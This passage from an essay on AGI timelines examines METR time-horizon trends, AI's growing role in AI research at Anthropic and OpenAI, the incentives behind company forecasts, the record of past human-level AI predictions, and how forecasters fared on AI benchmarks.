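The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. Later data support the faster rate. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months and more than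 tenfold if it doubles every three and a half months.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses a doubling time of four months. It compares three of the company's own models, about a year apart, by the length of the software tasks they could do:

- Claude Opus 3 (March 2024): about four minutes of human work
- Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025): about 90 minutes
- Claude Opus 4.6 (2026): 12 hours

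The last step is an eightfold increase, or three doublings in a year, which matches the four-month figure. But METR's 12-hour estimate has a wide margin of error, from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time over that year would be about seven months at the low end and a little over two months at the high end, so a single year's growth cannot show which rate is right. The longer series is better evidence, though most of its early models could do only very short tasks.

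In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. No one can therefore use these tasks to check whether the horizon has kept doubling since then.

### From sixteen hours to a year's work

If the trend holds, Anthropic expects that in 2027 AI will be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. Extending the same trend gives a date in 2028 for tasks that take a person a year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times the starting task length of 16 hours. Growth of that size takes about seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each.

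The doubling time would have to average about 33 months for the horizon to reach a working year only in 2045. That is more than eight times the recent figure and nearly five times the original seven months. Raising the target has much less effect. An 80,000-hour task, equal to a 40-year career, would take just over five more doublings, or less than two years at the recent rate.

However, this calculation uses a 50% success rate on software tasks, where AI is unusually strong. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The table repeats the calculation for a higher success rate and for a field where the horizon is a thousand times shorter than in software.

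| What has to reach 2,000 hours | Horizon in spring 2026 | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each | Doubling time for a 2045 date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 50% success | 16 hours | 7 | 2028 | 2030 | 33 months |
| Software tasks, 80% success | 3.1 hours | 9.3 | 2029 | 2031 | 25 months |
| A field 1,000 times behind, 50% success | about 1 minute | 17 | about 2032 | 2036 | 14 months |

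The last row is an illustration, not a measurement, but it matters most for a date in the 2040s. AGI has to do well even in the fields where AI is weakest, and a doubling time of 14 months in such a field would delay a year-long horizon until 2045. That is only twice the doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, which supports the dates in the 2030s, but it has far less data on those fields than on software.

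A steady slowdown would have the same effect as a slow constant rate. Suppose the first doubling from 16 hours takes four months and each later one takes 30% longer than the one before. The length of software tasks that AI can complete with 50% success would then reach 2,000 hours after about six years, in 2032. To delay this until 2045, each doubling would have to take about 70% longer than the last, and the seventh would take eight years.

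METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, and an exponential curve fits its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. But an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, looks just like an exponential in its early part. METR does not fit an S-curve because tiny changes in the data would greatly change the curve's upper limit. Forecasters therefore cannot use past measurements to determine when growth will slow. Anthropic accepts that its trends may turn out to be S-curves, because good research judgement may need a new idea or because chips and electricity may run short. It considers this unlikely, since nothing it measures has levelled off yet.

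### Why a year-long horizon need not be AGI

Even an AI that could complete year-long software tasks might be unable to replace the people who do such work. METR compares AI with newcomers, such as new employees or freelancers. An experienced employee knows the company, its customers and its code, and may finish in an hour what takes a newcomer a day. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

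Most jobs also involve other people and have goals that a computer cannot score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found that they scored substantially lower when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests, since code can pass every test and still be unfit to use.

Reliability is another obstacle. For Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon was just over three hours. Extrapolating from those two figures gives a 99% horizon of only about four minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more short tasks, but the estimate shows how much shorter the horizon becomes for work where one failure in a hundred is too many. Checking can make up for some of this unreliability, since companies already have ways of catching people's mistakes.

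A year-long task would also be very hard to test. METR would have to find several skilled people to each spend a year on it, then average their times. Splitting the year into short pieces would not help, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks. Forecasters who use the trend to predict when AGI will arrive therefore have to assume it will continue well past the point where anyone can measure it this way.

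### AI doing AI research

The companies hope to automate AI research first, so that AI speeds up the automation of other occupations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI systems may soon be able to design, build and train more capable successors, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

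Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on their own use of AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

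In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside check of an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

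Tests with a fixed goal give clearer results. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

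Anthropic still sees a large gap in its models' ability to choose what to work on. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time when it came from Mythos Preview. The 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only cases where the researcher had chosen badly. The increase is more informative, although it relies on Claude as the judge.

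The most important measure for forecasting a date is how much faster research as a whole is going. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic found that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Researchers can produce eight times as much code while their research speeds up less than twofold. Suppose that writing code used to take half of a researcher's time and now takes an eighth as long, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8, or 56%, of the original time, so research runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, research would only double in speed. A much larger speed-up would require AI to take over the other half of the work,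 including the choice of experiments, and the experiments to run faster or give more information.

OpenAI reports similar figures. By its own measurements, it met its September 2026 goal of having a "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June its agents had worked fewer total hours than its staff. These figures count running time, so the agents did not necessarily produce three times as much as the staff.

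The agents also needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks and computing power may limit the rest.

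The March 2028 target is roughly in line with METR's trend. If the horizon for software tasks doubles every four months, it would by then be between 700 and 1,000 hours, or four to six months of one person's work. An AI that could do software projects of that length might well carry out most of the experiments in a research programme. It could still depend on people to decide which programme to pursue, and OpenAI's definition allows for this, since people would still supervise the automated researcher. Meeting the target would therefore not show that AGI had arrived. But in its review, METR criticises Anthropic's earlier argument for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before anyone fully automates it.

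OpenAI also promises to slow or stop work on systems it cannot safeguard, but its restrictions in August 2026 had a limited effect on its research as a whole. In the week after it confined its Astra model to more secure environments, the computing power it gave to models of that class fell by 59% in the training runs it analysed. Researchers moved computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore delay a company's research much less than it delays that model.

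### How far to trust the companies

80,000 Hours gives two good reasons to take company leaders seriously: the leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, although too optimistic. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys and most members of forecasting panels have to rely on what the companies release.

People who doubt that AGI is near are less likely to found or join a company that is trying to build it. This selection would make the average forecast at such a company early even if everyone there were honest. It also makes agreement between the heads of several laboratories weaker evidence than it looks. The OpenAI staff vote of 2020 shows this effect more clearly than recent statements do, because staff voting for fun had little reason to impress investors.

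A company that needs tens of billions of dollars for data centres also has a financial reason to predict an early date, because it has to persuade investors that the returns will be large and will come soon. An early date helps with recruitment too, since a researcher may accept a lower salary or a harder job to be present when AGI arrives. It also gives a company a reason to seek lawmakers' attention, as Anthropic planned to do after its June announcement.

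Some analysts treat the investment itself as evidence, because companies are risking their own money on the forecast. Sarma and colleagues consider this circular because the firms that invest the most often make the boldest claims, so the investment and the claims seem to confirm each other. A company may also invest because it fears the consequences of a competitor reaching AGI first. That fear could justify enormous spending even if its managers thought AGI by 2030 unlikely.

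The same suspicion applies to later dates. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach from its larger competitors, and its case is stronger if theirs stalls. Sutton's companies also need language models to fall short. Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, has called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis", and his company would not obviously gain if AI could do all of its customers' work. These incentives can explain what each of them says without showing who is right.

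Companies' admissions against their own interest are more credible than their predictions, so they deserve extra weight. A laboratory trying to impress investors has little reason to report that AI has less than doubled the speed of its research, or that people had to step in on most of the longer tasks its agents completed. By these accounts, AI is a powerful assistant that still depends on people for direction.

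The predictions are hard to use because their wording is vague and they often lack probabilities. Amodei's statement doesn't specify how many people and tasks "almost all" may exclude. 80,000 Hours lists company leaders in January 2025 as giving AGI a 25% chance by 2026, but notes that their definition is unclear. The leaders usually name a year or a range without saying how likely it is. "By 2027" might mean a 30% chance or a 90% chance, which imply very different median dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more precise in 2023, when he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

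A forecast with a full set of probabilities can still be poorly reasoned. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. Five years earlier, he had given a 10% chance by 2045 and 50% by 2050. He acknowledged that he chose both the years and the size of the change by gut feeling, so the 2045 date is not based on a calculation.

Outsiders consider the future that the laboratories describe much less likely than the laboratories do. Gizmodo reports that LEAP's experts gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The question's wording confused some panelists, so the figure is only a rough guide.

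In January 2025, AI company leaders were predicting AGI in two to five years. 80,000 Hours expects progress to be slower than that, but perhaps only by a few years, which would still put AGI well before 2040. If AGI arrives in 2045, the wait will have been four to ten times as long as the leaders predicted.

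## How earlier dates for human-level AI have fared

People have been naming dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and every date that has passed was too early. Sceptics often cite this record against today's short forecasts, usually by quoting a few famous predictions. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these quotations to their original texts for Open Philanthropy and found that some make weaker claims than their reputation suggests and that at least one may be invented.

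### What the early forecasters wrote

The best-known early forecast is from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 (reprinted in 1965) that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People who quote this rarely add that Simon also expected humans to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). His doubt is fair on cost, since HLMI must do every task more cheaply than people. But Simon's claim about capability is clear, and no machine of 1980 or 1985 came close to meeting it.

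The British mathematician I. J. Good changed his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that such machines would set off explosive scientific progress in 1978. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at all intellectual work, would exist before the end of the century. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years. The 1965 forecast failed, but it claimed only a better-than-even chance, and a well-calibrated forecaster who gives such odds will be wrong nearly half the time.

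Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, because he denied saying it and the article was unreliable. It gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as nearly ready to explore the moon.

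People also misremember Hans Moravec's date of 2010. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's speed by that year. He then put the brain's speed at 10 trillion operations per second. He expected machines with human-level intelligence in about 2028. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls predicting the same speed in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The Nvidia A100 met that prediction in 2020, but by then Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's speed tenfold. In *Rise of the Robots*, written at the end of the 1990s, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

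| Forecaster | Made | What was to happen | By | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | A computer becomes world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work that people can | 1980 | Failed |
| Good | 1962 | Machines set off explosive progress in science | 1978 | Failed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
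| Minsky | 1967 | AI substantially solved | within a generation, so the 1990s | Failed |
| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1994, ±10 years | Failed |
| Moravec | 1988 | $10 million computer as fast as a brain | 2010 | Met, on his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level machines | about 2028 | Open |

AI has disappointed investors more than once, but nearly all of the failed promises about human-level AI come from one period. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, after which most researchers avoided such promises. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Muehlhauser knew of only three dates for human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all derived from trends in computing power.

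Even during the early wave of optimism, some leading scientists doubted that human-level AI was near. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future". Most early researchers published no date. Those who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so the surviving predictions probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

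### The poll of 1972

A poll avoids much of this problem because it includes people who would not have volunteered a date. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. They estimated how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years.

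The median answer was the 50-year option, which points to 2022. That date is imprecise because respondents seem to have had only five options: 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. Someone who expected a wait of 35 years would probably have chosen 50. If the views of those who chose 50 were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median was about 42 years, or 2014. Both years passed without human-level AI, and so did the dates given by nearly 60% of respondents. Only those who chose "more than 50 years" can still be right, and their answer can't be proved wrong because it has no end date.

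Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, uses Michie's 1972 poll to argue that AI researchers have not always predicted human-level AI in twenty years. The poll's median estimate was 50 years, longer than in almost all surveys over the next four decades, most of which gave 30 to 40. She counts 63 people who answered the question about human-level AI, compared with eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection of such forecasts. The typical computer scientist of 1972 was therefore far more cautious than Simon or Minsky, though still too optimistic. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and that he could only record samples of opinion.

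### Ninety-five predictions

The claim that experts always put AI about twenty years away rests mostly on Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We’re Predicting AI*. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

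Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He counted predictions of superintelligence, or of AI slightly below human level, as predictions of human-level AI. He also had to decide how to read vague phrases. "Within the twentieth century", written in 1965, means 2000 if read as a deadline and 1982 if read as a range, which puts AI either 35 or 17 years ahead.

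Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 predictions by experts (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other amateurs. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern of waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts had added nothing. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to possibly save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

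There are good theoretical reasons to expect predictions of AI's arrival to be poor. Experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, but nobody who predicts when AI will arrive finds out whether their method works. People are also much better at estimating how long a known kind of work will take than when someone will have a new idea. Forecasts based on computing power treat building AI as a known kind of work, and many include no argument that new ideas are unnecessary.

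The statistical evidence is weaker than the theory. With samples of 62 and 33, the margin of error on the difference between experts and amateurs is about 20 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference. Walsh found one in a larger survey in 2017. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, since updated), the survey's 200 AI experts gave a median of 2061 and its 548 non-experts gave 2039. The non-experts' median was 22 years away, close to the proverbial 20, while the experts' was 44 years away.

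The database was also far from a random sample. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a later version of it and found that 46 came from three groups:

- five from the earliest AI scientists
- 18 from a circle of futurists who met through mailing lists in the 1990s
- 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, held in 2011 and 2012

MIRI had ties to the last two groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, belonged to the futurists' circle, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website MIRI had created. Researchers with other contacts might have found quite different predictions. The median date in Kruel's interviews was 2035, about 23 years ahead, so if the 2012 version of the database already included them, they could account for a good part of the cluster. Much of the collection also relied on secondary sources, and Muehlhauser often found that these misreported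 the original predictions. Grace discovered that one entry accidentally duplicated the 1972 poll.

### Is it always twenty years away?

In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which AI researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the December 2024 survey. If respondents had still expected HLMI in 45 years, as they did in 2016, the 2024 survey would have given 2069. Instead, the expected wait fell by 27 years, to 18. Eight of those 27 years came from the passing of time, and the other 19 from respondents moving the date earlier.

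The saying fits the preceding decades somewhat better, although with a different number of years. The computer scientists of 1972 expected a wait of 50 years, and the machine learning researchers of 2016 expected 45, so the expected wait had hardly changed in 44 years. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions.

Forecasters who always place human-level AI the same number of years ahead are not necessarily acting in bad faith either. If they think it has the same chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened before, their median will always be the same distance away. A median 20 years ahead implies a yearly chance of 3.4%. At that rate, the probability of 70 years passing without human-level AI after 1956 was about 9%. Those years without it should have lowered the estimate of the yearly chance, as in Davidson's formula.

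Forecasters can reasonably push their dates back somewhat even if they do not assume a constant chance. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Once 2022 had passed without it, someone who held those views and had learned nothing else should have moved the median to about 2044. Moving a date back four years over a decade is therefore consistent with careful forecasting. Good moved his date back 16 years between 1962 and 1970, which is much harder to defend.

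The latest forecast is 18 years away, which is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious. A sceptic could argue that researchers have only now reached the traditional forecast of twenty years and will keep giving it. The next surveys can test this. If the forecast is still 18 years away in December 2028, a survey that month will give 2046.

A few forecasters have kept the same date as it approached. Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, which he calls one of his "key (and consistent) predictions". That date was 24 years away in 2005 and is now three years away. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, whose even-odds date is 2028, has by most accounts favoured that year since about the time Kruel interviewed him in 2011 or 2012. Both men named dates within their own careers and did not postpone them as they came closer, a risk that forecasters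 avoid according to the moving-horizon theory.

A forecaster may keep the same date because the evidence continues to support it or because he ignores the evidence, so consistency does not make a date accurate. Legg gave AGI by 2028 a 50% chance, so his forecast will not be refuted if AGI has not arrived by then.

### What the record can teach about 2045

Forecasts for the 2040s have been tested only slightly so far. If one forecaster in 2012 had given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2025 and another had given it 10%, its failure to arrive would favour the second by 1.8 to 1, because the second gave that outcome a probability of 90% and the first gave it 50%. A reader who trusted them equally at the start should now put about 64% on the second being the better guide. That is less evidence than many people would expect from thirteen years and two such different forecasts. Nothing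 has happened yet that could help a reader choose between forecasts made in 2026 for 2030 and those made for 2045.

Until human-level AI exists, a forecast can be proven wrong only once its date has passed, so a forecast of 2100 cannot fail in 2026, however poor the reasoning behind it. A list of failed predictions will therefore contain only optimistic ones, whether or not optimists reason worse than pessimists. If human-level AI arrives in 2031, confident forecasts that it would take until the 2040s will also have failed.

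The failure of Simon's forecast rules out 1980, but it is equally compatible with 2031 and 2045. It counts against an early date today only if it reveals a mistake that present forecasters share. Some of the old mistakes were specific to their time. Several of the field's founders believed that a program able to play great chess would contain the core of human intelligence, and many thought that scientists would soon understand how people think. Those who now expect AGI by 2030 rely on measured trends in computing power and in the length of tasks AI can complete, which could mislead them in other ways.

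Forecasts for 2040 to 2050 are still vulnerable to what a 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, called the "first-step fallacy". People who make this mistake see a simple program work and conclude that more effort along the same lines will produce a useful, intelligent machine. AI agents that excel at well-defined office tasks but fail at running a café suggest that this mistake is still easy to make. But that argument depends on how current systems perform, not on earlier forecasts such as Simon's.

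Armstrong and Sotala drew the more modest lesson that anyone who predicts a date for AI should be much less certain of it. If someone sure of 2028 became less certain, their median would move later, because hardly any time is left before 2028. Someone sure of the mid-2040s would have to move some probability into both the next ten years and the second half of the century. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), a follow-up that examined five predictions, found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than unaided judgement. Moravec's record is a reason for caution about models too, because he correctly predicted the price of computing decades in advance, but that told him little about when a computer would be able to think.

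## How forecasts of measurable milestones have fared

Forecasters who predict when human-level AI will arrive also predict nearer events, such as test scores, company revenues and solved problems in mathematics. The dates for many of these predictions have passed, so the results can show whether a group tends to expect progress too early or too late. In recent years AI has mostly done better on tests than forecasters expected. It is harder to say whether a date in the 2040s is therefore too late.

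### How to score a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

In 2022, participants in the XPT tournament forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The squared error was (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 for the experts. If AI had fallen short, the errors would have been 0.0005 and 0.007.

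A single question is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Someone who gives 2.3% to each of a hundred unrelated events should expect about two of them to happen. An average over many questions is better evidence, as long as the questions do not all depend on the same development.

### AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys cover individual tasks as well as human-level AI. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. The answers are hard to score because a laboratory may be able to build such a system but never do so. In 2023, each respondent estimated when four of 39 tasks would become feasible, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

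Forecasts from the 2016 survey have had the longest time to be tested. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the survey's 32 milestones with what AI could do about six years later and judged the researchers' overall sense of the pace "just right", though they had made large errors on individual tasks. The survey's published results gave 2026 as the date when AI would write a good high-school essay, but AI was writing such essays in 2022. When the article appeared, AI could not yet fold laundry or master the video game Angry Birds, which were also on the list.

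Grace and colleagues compared 18 of these tasks across the surveys and found that respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 tasks and earlier dates for three. Until about 2022, then, AI researchers showed no clear tendency to predict progress too late.

In 2023, surveyed AI researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They thought that by 2028 AI could probably build from scratch a website that processes payments, and fine-tune a language model without help. Both forecasts now look cautious, because programmers were already leaving long software projects largely to AI agents in late 2025.

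The researchers were most wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Clay Mathematics Institute announced a $1 million prize for each of the seven Millennium problems in 2000, and mathematicians have solved one since then.

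In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether solutions to the equations that describe how fluids flow always stay smooth. Nobody has independently validated the result, and Todd expects this could take several years. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the same model produced hundreds of other results. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI says the rest could contain errors.

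If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, AI solved a problem of this kind 28 years before 2054, the researchers' median date. A fatal gap in the proof would leave that forecast unresolved.

LEAP's panelists answered a similar question in 2025 and expected a shorter wait. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or higher. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who sits on the panel, estimated 7% by December 2027 and now calls that estimate "woefully off". If mathematicians accept the proof in its present form, a forecast of 10% will have a Brier score of 0.81.

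### The persuasion tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had an answer. Besides the one on the olympiad, three of these were about language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

| Result that AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
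| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. These errors are closely related, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to make all four.

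The same XPT forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The forecasters underestimated progress in software but overestimated it in industrial equipment, so they had no general bias towards expecting slow technological progress.

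The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but neither beat a rule that simply extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

An analyst at Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which paid them for accuracy, also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

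### LEAP's forecasts of test scores

LEAP's panelists began forecasting AI test scores in the summer of 2025. One of the tests was FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd forecast that the best AI score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. By his account, AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

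Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* confirms the first of these results, at 40.7%. The second may not be strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, published a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A wrong answer key marks correct solutions as failures, so corrections can raise scores without any progress in AI. But the corrections don't explain the forecast's error, because AI had already passed 32% a year early on the uncorrected problems.

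The result for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, is less certain. Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, and says that AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. The test's creators reported in June 2025 that the best model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones. If Todd's 53% refers to the medium problems, that score had already been reported before the panel made its forecasts. It is a large surprise only if it refers to the hard problems or to the whole set.

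Todd also writes that most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI reached it in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures from the survey of April and May are slightly higher for two of the three groups. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR published its result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, which exceeded only the public's forecast. But more than seven months of the year remained, and if the horizon doubles only every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to early 2025, it will pass six hours by the end of December.

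According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The XPT results support his claim about superforecasters, but the later LEAP forecasts do not, since by spring 2026 superforecasters expected slightly faster progress on the time horizon than experts did.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

A survey that the website AI Digest ran at the start of 2025 is also an exception to the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI. Its 421 respondents came mainly through social media and a newsletter, and most were early in their careers. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI compares the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

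| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
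| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right about two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Epoch AI was puzzled that the SWE-bench score stayed well below 90% and doubted that faulty problems were the reason, but an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 suggests they were. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems audited had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%, so the forecast of 88% was probably less wrong about AI's ability than it looks.

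Respondents' forecasts about dangerous abilities were less accurate. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score on these questions is 0.26, about the same as the score for answering 50% each time.

### Why test scores caught people out

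Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

He had also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, moving from 2% to 4% is as large a step as moving from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score gain two points in a year and expects two more the next year will forecast far too low. This pattern ends near the top of the scale, where a score has no room left to double.

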